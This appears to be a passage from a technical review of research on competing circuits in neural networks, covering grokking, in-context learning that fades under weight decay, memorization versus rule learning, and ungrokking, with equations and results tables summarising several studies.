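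This delay resembles grokking, and Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether it too came from competition between two separate subnetworks. If it did, subnetworks that generalize should share few parts with those that don't, and the smallest subnetwork that matches the full model should shrink when the model switches to a compact general solution. They searched for subnetworks by removing attention heads and perceptron layers while keeping the outputs close to the full model's. Neither expectation held. The same nine heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that did not generalize at all, and were already there just before generalization began. The smallest subnetwork that matched the full model grew sharply as the model generalized.

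At least four of the nine heads attend to words that appear in both sentences, as a word-overlap heuristic would require. Removing three of the nine cut accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped from 86.7% to 3.6%, though removing such heads might be expected to help on these difficult sentences. Accuracy on ordinary examples fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. The later heads evidently use what the early ones compute. This coupling has the opposite sign, because the slow solution favors keeping the fast one.

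The result doesn't show that the heuristic kept its full influence on the answer. A head could affect the output directly at first and later serve mainly as input to other heads. It would then survive while its direct contribution to the logits fell, which is suppression as defined here. Bhaskar and colleagues did not measure that contribution separately. They also found similar patterns in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but caution that much larger models may generalize differently.

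Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, tracked an early solution through the pretraining of language models. A bigram prediction of the next token is based on the current token alone. Language models make similar predictions early in training and better ones later. At a series of checkpoints, Chang and Bergen kept the embeddings and normalization parameters and looked for a small set of the other weights that would reproduce bigram predictions with the rest set to zero.

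In Pythia 1B, which has about a billion parameters, such sets of weights existed throughout training. Their match to bigram predictions peaked more than two thousand steps after the full model had begun to move away from those predictions. The fast solution was therefore still improving while its effect on the model's behavior was becoming harder to see, as one would expect if the model were outgrowing it. It later became slightly harder to isolate, as the correlation with bigram predictions that 500,000 weights could achieve fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at step 143,000. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model had partly reused these weights for more refined predictions.

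The search method can produce false positives, since it finds fairly good bigram predictors even in randomly initialized networks, especially when given trained embeddings. Deletion experiments provide stronger evidence. Deleting the bigram weights, which were less than 0.2% of the total in some models, badly damaged the trained models and left them repeating a single frequent token, while deleting the same number of random weights had almost no effect.

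Behavioral evidence also suggests that simple heuristics remain important. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) examined models at many points in training and found that word frequency, short-range word statistics and similarity in meaning to the context explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities the models gave to words. This measures only outputs, so a later circuit could be producing the same predictions as an earlier one. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) cites earlier work in which new attention heads took over a task while the algorithm stayed the same. The loss of a particular head is therefore weak evidence that the network has lost the solution.

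Some networks abandon their early solution. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes small transformers that first learn a shortcut and later the true rule. By the time the two-layer models generalized, 96–100% of their attention heads met the paper's test for implementing the true rule, including heads that had begun with the shortcut. In models with two heads per layer, one head learned the shortcut early. The first head to follow the true rule appeared at epoch 960 on average in these models, compared with epoch 3,226 in models with one head per layer. The early solution may have sped up the later one, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference is uncertain. The change also did not always last, and in some runs the share of heads that passed the test had fallen to about two-thirds by the end of training.

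## In-context learning that fades only under weight decay

Gradient starvation does not make a fast solution shrink, yet many networks lose in-context learning (ICL) after they have learned it. The most detailed model of this disappearance combines the shared output error with weight decay. Here, ICL is the fast solution and in-weights learning (IWL) the slow one.

### The first report

Singh and colleagues discovered the fading by training for up to 50 million steps. Earlier work with the same settings had stopped after 500,000, before ICL reached its peak. ICL faded even as the training loss kept falling. It also faded when they replaced the images of characters with token embeddings from the LLaMA language models.

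Adding layers made no consistent difference. ICL faded at a similar rate at every depth, and its peak was lower in an 18-layer network than in a 12-layer one. Widening the network raised the peak and slowed the fading. To find out why, Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that only ICL or only IWL could solve. Greater width helped IWL but did not consistently help ICL. Wider networks therefore kept ICL for longer even though IWL had become easier to learn. The researchers took this as a sign that the ICL and IWL circuits compete for space in the residual stream.

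These runs used no weight decay or other explicit regularization. When Singh and colleagues added a squared-weight penalty to the loss, ICL stopped fading, at least for as long as they trained, and at some strengths IWL faded instead. With a coefficient above 0.0001, ICL faded again but IWL did not replace it, so the penalty was probably too strong for either solution.

### Two circuits with separate jobs

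Nguyen and Reddy looked for the simplest network that would show the same behavior. Their data set contains K items, each a random vector of 63 numbers with a label of +1 or −1. A training sequence consists of N = 100 labelled items from this set, followed by a target item that matches one of them. The network can copy the matching item's label from the sequence or memorize all K labels. They test ICL with entirely new items, and IWL with familiar items but without the target's match in the sequence.

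Their transformer has one attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). When K is well below 10,000, it memorizes the labels and never learns ICL. When K is well above 10,000, it learns ICL abruptly after a long plateau. Near the threshold, networks that differ only in their random starting weights end up with one ability or the other, and rarely with something in between.

To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy used their minimal model, which adds one logit from each circuit:

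z = z_ATT + z_MLP

The MLP receives only the target item, so it can contribute only what it has memorized. The attention circuit has two adjustable numbers. The first, β, sets how strongly attention favors items that resemble the target. If different items have nothing in common, the matching item gets a share exp(β)/(exp(β) + N − 1) of the attention, which is 1% at β = 0 and 92% at β = 7. The second, w, sets the size of the logit the network produces from the label that attention retrieves. ICL works once both are large.

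Nguyen and Reddy assumed that the circuits are independent instead of deriving this model from the full transformer. They then checked the model's predictions against the transformer.

### How each circuit slows the other

Let φ be the MLP's logit in favor of an item's correct label. The average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label is:

c1 = average of 1/(1 + exp(φ)) over the K items

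It starts at about 0.5 and falls toward zero as the MLP memorizes. Early in training, the attention circuit obeys approximately:

dw/dt = (c1/N)·(exp(β) − c2·w)

dβ/dt = (c1/N)·w·exp(β)

c2 also depends on the MLP's predictions, but it lies between 0 and 1 and matters little while w is small. Both rates contain c1, so the attention circuit can grow only from the error that the MLP leaves. If the MLP memorizes everything first, ICL never forms, even though the two circuits share no weights.

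Both rates also contain 1/N, because attention spread evenly over 100 items puts only 1% of its weight on the matching one. This causes the long plateau. As β grows, exp(β) speeds up the growth of both numbers, and the plateau ends abruptly. During the plateau, the attention circuit barely changes the output, so it has almost no effect on memorization.

The coupling then reverses direction. Once the network has learned ICL, attention adds w to the correct label's logit on every training sequence, which multiplies the remaining error by roughly exp(−w). At w = 5.25, the error on an item that the MLP has not memorized is about 0.005 instead of 0.5, so memorization continues, but about a hundred times more slowly.

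### The fading law

Without weight decay, w keeps growing at a decreasing rate, as in the earlier cross-entropy model, so ICL does not fade.

Nguyen and Reddy then add a penalty of λw²/2. After the network has learned ICL, the part of the loss that depends on w is approximately:

L = c3·exp(−w) + λw²/2, where c3 = average of exp(−φ) over the K items

Like c1, c3 measures what the MLP has yet to memorize. It starts near 1 and falls toward zero. Gradient descent changes w at the rate:

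dw/dt = c3·exp(−w) − λw

The first term is the remaining error, which strengthens the attention circuit, and the second is weight decay. They balance when w·exp(w) = c3/λ. The Lambert function W gives the solution to equations of this form, since W(x) is the number that gives x when multiplied by its own exponential. The fading law is therefore:

w = W(c3/λ)

The table shows the result for λ = 0.001, assuming for simplicity that the MLP gives every item the same logit, so that c3 = exp(−φ).

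| c3 | MLP's logit φ | Attention's logit w | Total logit | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 0.0052 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.75 | 6.35 | 0.0017 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.09 | 9.30 | 0.00009 |

The fast solution's contribution falls from 5.25 to 0.09, so it is suppressed rather than merely outgrown. Differentiating the balance condition shows that each unit added to the MLP's logit removes w/(1 + w) units from attention's, which is 0.84 at w = 5.25 and 0.64 at w = 1.75. Because this fraction is always below one, the total logit keeps rising and the training loss keeps falling while ICL disappears.

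Here w only approaches zero, whereas in the two-equation model the better solution could drive the other exactly to zero. The penalty on a small w is proportional to its square, so weight decay pushes w down less strongly as w shrinks. This makes little practical difference, since a logit of 0.09 hardly affects any prediction.

The law also assumes that memorization is slow enough for w to keep up. The remaining error can only push w upward, so w cannot fall faster than decay alone would reduce it. With λ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01, a tenfold fall takes at least 230,000 steps of plain gradient descent. At Nguyen and Reddy's default decay of 10⁻¹⁰, the same fall would take more than two trillion steps. To see fading in the minimal model, they raised the decay on w and β to 0.001.

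They also varied the weight decay on attention in the full transformer. For each run, they recorded when ICL accuracy fell to 90% after reaching at least 99%. Stronger decay made ICL fade sooner. With weak decay, ICL had not faded by the end of training, and with very strong decay, the network never learned it.

### Limited capacity or relative learning rates

One explanation for why a larger K leads to ICL is that the network has room to memorize only a limited number of labels. Nguyen and Reddy propose instead that the MLP could memorize the whole set, but attention learns ICL before the MLP finishes.

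In their equations, which possibility occurs depends on the total of c1 over training, which measures how much learning signal the MLP leaves for attention. If the MLP cannot memorize the set, c1 stays above zero, the total grows without limit, and attention eventually learns ICL, however slowly it starts. If the MLP can memorize the set, the total is finite, and ICL appears only if twice this total exceeds the amount attention needs, about 2.5·N when β starts at zero.

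To find out which case applied, they trained standalone MLPs on sets of 500 to 50,000 items. The total was finite throughout that range and grew roughly as K^0.7. An MLP could memorize 10,000 items almost perfectly, and this is about the set size at which the full transformer switches to ICL. The transformer therefore used ICL on sets that it had the capacity to memorize.

The race also predicts how the threshold depends on context length. The amount attention needs is proportional to N, and the amount the MLP leaves is proportional to K^0.7, so the two are equal when K is proportional to N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. The measured exponent in the full transformer was 1.41. Doubling the context length therefore raises the threshold about 2.7-fold. A fixed limit on how many labels the MLP can store would not explain this increase, because the MLP memorizes items, not contexts.

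Other predictions also held in the full transformer. The median time to learn ICL rose in proportion to N, and the time varied widely between runs because it depends exponentially on the starting value of β. A less obvious prediction is that learning starts from chance imbalances in the labels. If a context contains more +1 than −1 labels, the target is more likely to be +1, and this slight hint first pushes w in the right direction. When Nguyen and Reddy gave every context exactly 50 of each label, many runs never learned ICL.

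A further prediction links the losses on the two tests. While ICL is strong, its loss on new items is about exp(−w). On an IWL test, attention has no match to find, so it settles on some other item, whose label is wrong half the time. A wrong label costs about w, which makes the average loss w/2. At w = 5, for example, the ICL loss is 0.007 and the IWL loss is 2.5. In general:

IWL loss ≈ −½·log(ICL loss)

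After ICL fades, the same relation should hold with the two losses swapped, because the MLP now produces large logits of random sign for new items. Runs in which ICL faded closely matched both curves.

This match supports the assumption that the logits add, but it is weak evidence that attention's logit shrank. If attention kept its logit w and only the MLP's logit ξ grew, the ICL loss would be about (ξ − w)/2 and the IWL loss about ½·exp(−(ξ − w)), which satisfy the second relation to within 0.35. Accuracy on new items would fall to chance whether or not attention's logit shrank. The effect of stronger decay on the time of fading is better evidence of suppression, because an attention circuit that was merely outgrown would lose its influence even without decay.

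The experiments rule out limited capacity as the cause of the threshold in this network but, as Nguyen and Reddy acknowledge, not in others. Capacity also matters under the fading law, because ICL fades only when c3 falls to about λ or below. A network that can't memorize thoroughly enough to reach that level should keep ICL permanently.

Gibson and colleagues found evidence of both effects in their two-layer transformers, at different numbers of Markov chains. Below about 94 chains, the network memorizes without first learning the induction head. This threshold depends on how fast the network learns each solution. When they slowed only the gradient that builds the induction head's first step, leaving the architecture unchanged, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain that produced the sequence, the threshold rose about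 tenfold.

With more than 94 chains, the induction head forms before the network memorizes the chains. The delay before memorization grows as the number of chains, K, approaches a second threshold, estimated at 7,000. This delay is roughly proportional to 1/(7,000 − K)², so it would be about 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000. Whether ICL appears in these networks seems to depend on learning rates, but Gibson and colleagues attribute the second threshold to the limited capacity of the circuit that stores the chains. They expect ICL to last indefinitely above this threshold, which is an extrapolation, since no finite run can show that a network will never memorize the chains.

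### Why attention needs the stronger decay

Nguyen and Reddy's transformer lost in-context learning only when they applied heavier weight decay to attention than to the MLP. Most training runs use the same weight decay for the whole network, so this result seriously limits the explanation.

Including the cost of memorization in the model shows why the imbalance is necessary. Suppose that a logit of φ for every item costs the MLP a squared norm of M·φ², compared with w² for attention. If the two circuits have decay rates λ_MLP and λ_ATT, training minimizes:

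exp(−(w + φ)) + ½·λ_ATT·w² + ½·λ_MLP·M·φ²

At the minimum, λ_ATT·w = λ_MLP·M·φ, so the ratio of the two logits is:

w/φ = M·λ_MLP/λ_ATT

Memorizing thousands of unrelated labels should take far more norm than learning one rule for copying them, so M should be large. Under equal decay, attention then supplies nearly all of the final logit. Memorization can dominate only if the decay on attention is more than M times the decay on the MLP. In the minimal model's fading runs, that ratio was ten million. A real MLP's weight-decay penalty need not rise with the square of its logit, but the effect should be in the same direction.

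This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that ICL lasted and IWL faded when they penalized all the weights equally. It also fits their selective experiments, in which ICL faded less when they applied decay only to a part that stores memorized labels, either the MLP layers or the network that encodes the images. Decay on only the attention layers did not prevent the fading.

The remaining conflict is that Singh and colleagues' networks lost ICL without any weight decay, whereas under Nguyen and Reddy's model they should have kept it. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that the effects of a single decay setting on different circuits are hard to separate in complex models. That could explain why moderate decay helped ICL, but not why ICL faded without decay.

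The choice of optimizer doesn't obviously resolve the conflict either. Singh and colleagues used Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. This would offset much of the exp(−w) slowdown and speed up memorization, but it would not by itself reverse the gradient on w, which stays positive as long as attention gives the right answer. Their networks must therefore contain some further coupling.

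### Fading without weight decay

In a later replication with a much smaller network, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025, *Softmax ≥ Linear*) trained a transformer to classify points on a sphere. Each point belongs to the nearest of five class vectors, which the network never sees. Each context contains 30 labelled points. The network can solve the task in context by a version of kernel gradient descent. It uses a kernel, a function that measures similarity, to compare the query with each labelled point, and gives more weight to the labels of nearby points.

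The researchers limited the training data to m sets of class vectors so that the network could memorize them. With m = 2, it did so almost immediately. With 4, 8 or 16 sets, ICL appeared and then faded, and with 512 or 2,048 it lasted much longer. They trained with Adam and don't mention weight decay.

Because the network has only one attention layer, the researchers could inspect its weights directly. At the peak of ICL, the weights resembled those that theory predicts for kernel gradient descent, but by the end of training they no longer did. This is evidence that training had removed the early mechanism, although the final weights were hard to interpret.

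In Nguyen and Reddy's task, an item always has the same label, so the MLP can memorize it without looking at the context. In this task, a point's label depends on which set of class vectors is in use, and the network has to infer the set from the context. Both solutions therefore need the network's only attention head. This difference may explain the result, since competition for shared heads is a leading explanation of why in-context learning fades without weight decay.

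A rival account doesn't involve competing circuits. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) studied sequences of examples, where each sequence follows a linear rule drawn from a fixed training set of T rules. They used kernel regression, which adjusts only the weights on a fixed collection of features, so the model can't build a new circuit or take one apart.

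The best predictor for the training data averages the T rules, giving more weight to those that fit the examples in the context. The best predictor for new rules ignores the training set and fits a line to the context, with a small correction for noise. Turnbull and Simon show that the second predictor is approximately a simplified version of the first. When the first is written as a sum of polynomial terms, the terms up to degree three nearly reproduce the second. Kernel models learn low-degree terms first, so they generalize before they memorize.

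The researchers confirmed this with networks whose hidden weights stay essentially fixed. Error on new rules was lowest once the network fully learned the degree-three term, then rose again after roughly ten million training samples as the network learned higher-degree terms. The degree-three term did not have to shrink, because the higher-degree terms were uncorrelated with it on the training data. This corresponds to zero overlap in the two-equation model, so the generalizing solution was outgrown.

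Turnbull and Simon also tested the idea on 12-layer transformers, all trained on 256 rules. They varied the rules' kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, because in their theory such higher-order statistics drive memorization. Reducing the kurtosis delayed memorization, and a network trained on rules with zero kurtosis kept generalizing throughout the run. The number of rules and the size of the network stayed the same, which counts against any explanation based only on how many rules the network can store.

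These transformer results concern the timing of memorization and do not show whether the early circuit stayed intact. It evidently did not in other networks, since the induction head's attention pattern disappeared in Gibson and colleagues' experiments and the weights for kernel gradient descent disappeared in Dragutinović and colleagues'. Fixed features can explain why performance on new tasks gets worse but can't explain those internal changes. Turnbull and Simon's theory also covers only linear rules with Gaussian inputs.

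### Keeping both solutions by resetting the embeddings

Weight decay preserves only some kinds of ICL. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori et al., 2024) distinguishes conditional ICL, which works on familiar tokens, from structural ICL, which also works when a token's embedding is a random vector. A random embedding carries no learned information, so structural ICL can rely only on the token's role in the sequence.

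They found that structural ICL disappears early in the training of ordinary language models. In several training runs of BERT, they used a probe to test whether the model represented a random token as a noun or an adjective depending on its position in the sentence. The probe's accuracy rose early and then fell to chance. The language model Pythia-1.4B showed a similar rise and fall on simple syllogisms that contained an unfamiliar token.

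In a small transformer trained on an artificial part-of-speech task, structural ICL, which works on new items, vanished while conditional ICL often remained. Raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 had little or no effect on the loss of structural ICL. Singh and colleagues tested ICL on characters from the training set, so their results are compatible with this one. Together, the results mean that weight decay can preserve ICL on familiar items without preserving it on new ones.

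Active forgetting, a method from earlier work on multilingual models, made structural ICL nearly perfect, but IWL disappeared. The method replaces all the token embeddings with new random ones at regular intervals, here every 1,000 steps. The network can't store anything lasting in them, so it has to keep using the context.

Anand and colleagues then stopped the resets partway through training, a method they call temporary forgetting. The network went on to memorize common tokens while keeping structural ICL for rare and unseen ones. When they stopped the resets too early, the network kept structural ICL only some of the time.

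Limited capacity doesn't easily explain this outcome, because the same architecture held both solutions after a different training history. The outcome also departs from the two-equation model, in which the starting point can't affect which solutions survive. The resets may leave rare tokens with embeddings that still look random, so that structural ICL stays useful on the training data, whereas ordinary training gradually removes the need for it.

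The loss of structural ICL may also differ from the fading of w. In ordinary training, the embeddings of nouns and adjectives separate into two clusters, far from the random vectors the network started with. Structural ICL disappears at about the time this separation becomes detectable. The attention circuit might still work but respond only to the clustered embeddings, in which case its contribution would have collapsed for random tokens but not for familiar ones.

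A short intervention restored the ability in GPT-2 large, an older language model. Anand and colleagues fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps, replacing about 10% of the tokens in each batch with random embeddings and restoring the original embeddings after every step. They tested the model on syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", and scored it by comparing its probabilities for Z and Y. When X was an unseen token, accuracy rose from 0.02 to 0.927. Accuracy with familiar tokens hardly changed, from 0.933 to 0.923. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text did not help with unseen tokens.

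The starting score of 0.02 is far below the 0.5 that guessing would give, so the model strongly preferred Y, which is the answer it would get by copying whatever followed the earlier X. At least part of the failure therefore came from a competing response, not just a missing ability. The quick recovery suggests that much of the reasoning circuit was still in place, but without ablations we can't rule out that the model relearned it.

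## Why weight decay removes memorization in grokking

Weight decay often protected in-context learning, probably because one rule for copying labels needs less weight norm than storing thousands of labels. In grokking, the general rule also needs less weight norm than memorization, but the network learns it more slowly, so weight decay works against the fast solution. Varma and colleagues based their explanation of grokking on this difference in weight norm.

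### Three ingredients

Their account requires a memorizing circuit and a rule circuit that both fit the training data, though only the rule circuit is right on new inputs. The rule circuit must also be more efficient, producing the same logit with a smaller parameter norm, and the network must learn it more slowly than it memorizes.

Memorization soon brings the cross-entropy close to zero, but training also minimizes the weight-decay penalty. The memorizing circuit and the circuit that computes the rule both raise the logit of the correct label, so training can replace some of the first circuit's contribution with an equal contribution from the second. This lowers the weight norm without changing the network's predictions on the training data.

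The circuits therefore share a limited weight norm, but only because they also share an output. If each had its own output and error, decay would hold each circuit's norm at a separate level. Without decay, neither would shrink as long as both were right on every training example.

Varma and colleagues don't settle why the rule takes longer to learn. In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP, Varma suggested that memorizing one example is useful by itself, whereas the parts of a general rule help only when combined.

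### A simulation with two lookup tables

To check that these ingredients are enough to produce grokking, Varma and colleagues simulated two circuits as fixed lookup tables. On a training input, both tables give the correct label a score of 1 and every other label 0. On a test input, the rule's table still picks the correct label, but memorization's table picks a wrong one. Training adjusts only the strengths of the tables, wG for the rule and wM for memorization. With 113 labels, the losses before weight decay are:

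training loss = log(1 + 112·exp(−(wG + wM)))

test loss = −log(exp(wG)/(exp(wG) + exp(wM) + 111))

Each strength is the product of two subweights, and the gradient on one subweight is proportional to the other. One subweight of each pair starts at zero. The other starts at 1 for memorization and 0.005 for the rule, so the initial gradient toward the rule is 200 times smaller. The starting values affect only the speed of learning, because the simulation models the norm separately. P_G and P_M are the norms of the rule and memorization at strength 1, and a larger P means a less efficient circuit.

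| Run | P_G | P_M | Rule's starting subweight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | The rule grows noticeably only by step 2,500, then replaces memorization. Test loss falls late. |
| Rule less efficient | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | The rule never grows, and test loss stays high. |
| Equal speeds | 1 | 2 | 1 | Test loss falls along with training loss, so there is no grokking. |

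The difference in speed produces the delay, and the difference in efficiency produces the replacement.

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) tested the role of speed in real networks by training small transformers of many widths on modular division and recording how long each took to generalize. To time memorization separately, they trained the same architectures on random labels that carried the same amount of information. The smaller networks, even those with ample capacity to memorize the data, generalized faster than they could memorize, and their test accuracy rose without a delay. Larger networks memorized faster, and a consistent delay appeared at roughly the size where memorization became faster than generalization. Song and Ye caution that their generalization times may include some memorization, but the pattern agrees with the equal-speed run.

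### When memorization reaches zero

Whether weight decay removes memorization completely depends on how a circuit's norm grows with its strength. In a network with κ layers, ReLU units and no biases, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Varma and colleagues therefore give a circuit of strength w the norm P·w^(1/κ). For a fixed total logit wG + wM, the weight-decay penalty is proportional to:

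P_G²·wG^(2/κ) + P_M²·wM^(2/κ)

If κ is below 2, each term rises faster than the strength itself, so the first small amount of logit from either circuit costs almost nothing. At the cheapest split, a little more logit costs the same from either circuit:

P_G²·wG^(2/κ − 1) = P_M²·wM^(2/κ − 1)

Solving for the ratio of the strengths gives:

wM/wG = (P_G/P_M)^(2κ/(2 − κ))

| κ | Memorization's strength relative to the rule's, if P_M is twice P_G | The same, if P_M is 10% larger than P_G |
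|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.83 |
| 1.2 | 1/8 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1/64 | 0.56 |
| 1.8 | 1/262,144 | 0.18 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 0 |

At κ = 2, a circuit's squared norm is proportional to its strength, so the rule always needs less squared norm per unit of logit than memorization does. Above 2, each additional unit requires less squared norm as a circuit grows, so splitting the logit between two circuits takes more than producing it all with the more efficient one. In both cases, the more efficient circuit ends up producing the entire logit.

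Theorem D.4 in Varma and colleagues' paper gives the same result for any number of circuits that produce identical logits on the training data. It also shows that if the penalty is the sum of the parameters' absolute values raised to the power q, the threshold is κ = q, so a penalty on absolute values (q = 1) already eliminates the less efficient circuit at κ = 1. The simulation used the usual squared penalty and κ = 1.2, so at the optimum memorization keeps an eighth of the rule's strength. By the same formula, in the run where the rule is less efficient, it should eventually reach an eighth of memorization's strength. The paper describes the rule as never growing in that run, so it presumably stayed small throughout.

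The same exponent explains why the losing solution could reach exactly zero in the two-equation model but not in Nguyen and Reddy's. If a strength is the product of two equal weights, their squared norm is proportional to the size of the strength, which corresponds to κ = 2, whereas a penalty on w² corresponds to κ = 1.

The theorem identifies the best split but does not guarantee that training finds it. When κ is above 2, a very weak circuit has such a high weight-decay penalty per unit of logit that decay shrinks it again, even if it would have the lower penalty at full strength. With P_M twice P_G, the rule needs at least 1/64 of memorization's strength to keep growing at κ = 3, and 1/16 at κ = 4. An early solution could therefore survive only because it formed first.

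No single κ is likely to describe a trained network. Varma pointed out on AXRP that real circuits change in form instead of just scaling up and down, and that a network with enough capacity may duplicate a circuit to strengthen it. Two separate copies give twice the logit for twice the squared norm, which corresponds to κ = 2.

### Accuracy, loss and norm

Test accuracy in the simulation jumps from 0% to 100% when wG passes wM. The same jump would occur if memorization kept its full strength and the rule outgrew it, so the jump is not evidence of suppression. In real networks the rise is more gradual because the rule's confidence varies across inputs, as Varma explained.

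Test loss is more informative than accuracy. With the simulation's settings, memorization alone would settle at a logit of about 7. At the final optimum, its logit is about 1 and the rule's is about 7.5, which gives the correct test label a probability of 0.94. If memorization had stayed at 7, accuracy would still be 100%, but the probability would be only 0.60.

The falling total norm is the best evidence of suppression in the simulation. The squared norm is the sum of one term per circuit, and the rule's term only grows, so any fall must come from memorization. Between the two optima, the squared norm falls by about two-thirds. If the rule had merely outgrown memorization, the squared norm would have risen by more than a quarter.

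This argument is weaker for a real network, where some of the norm may belong to weights that contribute to neither circuit. In one grokking run that Varma and colleagues examined, the norm fell between steps 200 and 1,500 while their estimates of both circuits' logits were still rising.

### Why memorization becomes more expensive

A rule for addition already covers any new pair of numbers, so extra training examples should not affect its efficiency. Memorization has to store each new answer, so its efficiency should fall as the dataset grows. Varma and colleagues infer that there is a critical dataset size above which the rule is more efficient than memorization.

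They tested this on addition modulo 113, using one-layer transformers that contained, as far as possible, only one of the circuits. To get networks that only memorized, they trained on random labels. To get networks that only used the rule, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which more than 95% of the logits' norm matched the known trigonometric algorithm. They varied the dataset size, weight decay and random seed, and compared the norms of networks that produced similar logits.

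Memorization needed more norm as the dataset grew, while the rule needed about the same amount at every size. Both circuits' efficiency also varied considerably between seeds, so the critical dataset size differs from run to run. One limitation is that networks trained on random labels may memorize differently from networks that could also learn a rule.

The formula for wM/wG doesn't contain the strength of weight decay, because it scales the penalties on both circuits equally. Changing the strength should alter how long the replacement takes but not which circuit remains.

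### Ungrokking

If weight decay favors the rule only because memorizing a large dataset requires large weights, removing data should reverse the outcome. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they learned the rule, then continued training on a small subset. They used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds for each. On the smaller subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%, an effect they call ungrokking.

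The change was abrupt as subset size varied, and it occurred at the same size for different strengths of weight decay. The researchers also observed ungrokking on many of nine other tasks, usually at a subset size that did not depend on weight decay. Varma recalled on AXRP that weaker decay made ungrokking slower, as the theory requires, but the paper does not report that result.

The strongest evidence for the efficiency account is that a network can abandon a rule it has already learned when some training examples are removed. This intervention changes very little. The rule is still right on every remaining example, and no new example contradicts it, unlike in most cases of catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses an ability while training on different data. Removing examples mainly lets the network memorize the rest with smaller weights. A theory in which grokking is only the slow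 discovery of a good representation doesn't explain why the network would later abandon it.

Ungrokking also distinguishes the effect of a circuit's weight norm from the effect of the order in which the network learns its circuits. In ordinary grokking, the network loses the circuit it learned first, but in ungrokking it loses the rule, which it had learned thoroughly before memorization became the solution that needs less weight norm.

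Accuracy could have fallen without the rule weakening if new memorized answers overrode it on the test inputs. Varma and colleagues therefore estimated each circuit's logit at the end of these runs. Among networks with similar total norm, the ratio of the rule's logit to memorization's rose across six orders of magnitude as dataset size increased. Weight decay limits how large either logit can become, so a range that wide requires at least one circuit to nearly vanish at one end. The estimates are imperfect because they tend to include some of memorization's output in the rule's logit.

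### Semi-grokking

Near the critical dataset size, the theory allows the network to end with either one circuit or a mixture that is right on only some of the test inputs. Varma and colleagues call the late rise to partial accuracy semi-grokking. The theory doesn't strictly predict it, because a stable mixture of equally efficient circuits requires κ to be below 2.

To look for semi-grokking, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six clearly showed semi-grokking at the end, including one with 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at partial accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. One network, trained on 1,532 examples, reached about 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its norm then dropped suddenly, and its test accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and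 colleagues suspect that gradient descent had found a more efficient version of the rule.

These plateaus could be mixtures of memorization and an inefficient version of the rule, but they do not establish that κ is below 2. A network would also drift very slowly from one circuit to the other if κ were close to 2 and weight decay penalized the two almost equally. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports semi-grokking in other networks, over a range about 1,000 training examples wide at every model size tested, such as 2,000 to 3,000 examples for a hidden size of 64.

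The critical size also depends on training history. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, whereas networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. The simulation cannot reproduce this difference, because at κ = 1.2 its loss has a single minimum that training should reach from any start. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because initialization and training history affect which version of each circuit a network finds. In their ungrokking runs, starting from the learned rule always led to a lower final training loss than starting from random weights, so the networks trained from scratch had evidently not found the best solution.

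### Holding the norm fixed

Truong, Doan and colleagues later tested whether the total norm has to fall before a network can generalize (*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, 2026). They first measured the norm at which an unconstrained network grokked. They then trained matched networks on addition modulo 59, rescaling all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value.

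The networks grokked at every norm tested in this experiment, but much later at higher ones. The median time to grok rose from 1,492 steps at 0.85 times the natural norm to 27,925 steps at 1.3 times. At the highest norm, no network grokked within 20,000 steps, but most did by 30,000. Stopping at 20,000 steps would therefore have made it seem that a high norm prevents grokking.

The norm therefore does not need to fall, but the result is compatible with the efficiency account. At a fixed norm, the network can still lower its training loss by shifting norm from memorization to the rule. The delay may arise because a larger norm allows larger logits, which leave exponentially less residual error to drive this shift. Truong and colleagues did not manipulate the circuits separately, so their experiment doesn't show whether memorization shrank.

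In Truong and colleagues' experiment, increasing the norm of the weights 1.5-fold lengthened the delay about 19-fold, whereas increasing the learning rate eightfold shortened it by a factor of at most about three. This counts against explaining grokking by the effective learning rate alone, meaning the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) argues that this ratio, not the norm itself, drives grokking. In a transformer with layer normalization, however, fixing the norm of any one group of weights had a much weaker effect, because normalization makes the size of the logits depend less on the size of the weights.

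In natural runs, the norm does usually fall. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tracked it in 14 networks with a clear delay before generalization. In the median network, the norm at generalization was 42% of its value at memorization. In a larger sweep of 384 configurations, nearly all networks grokked with a weight decay of 1 or more, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that memorization is stable when weight decay is below a threshold. This would contradict the prediction that the strength of decay affects only when networks grok, but training stopped after 150,000 steps, so some of the networks that failed to grok may have done so with more training.

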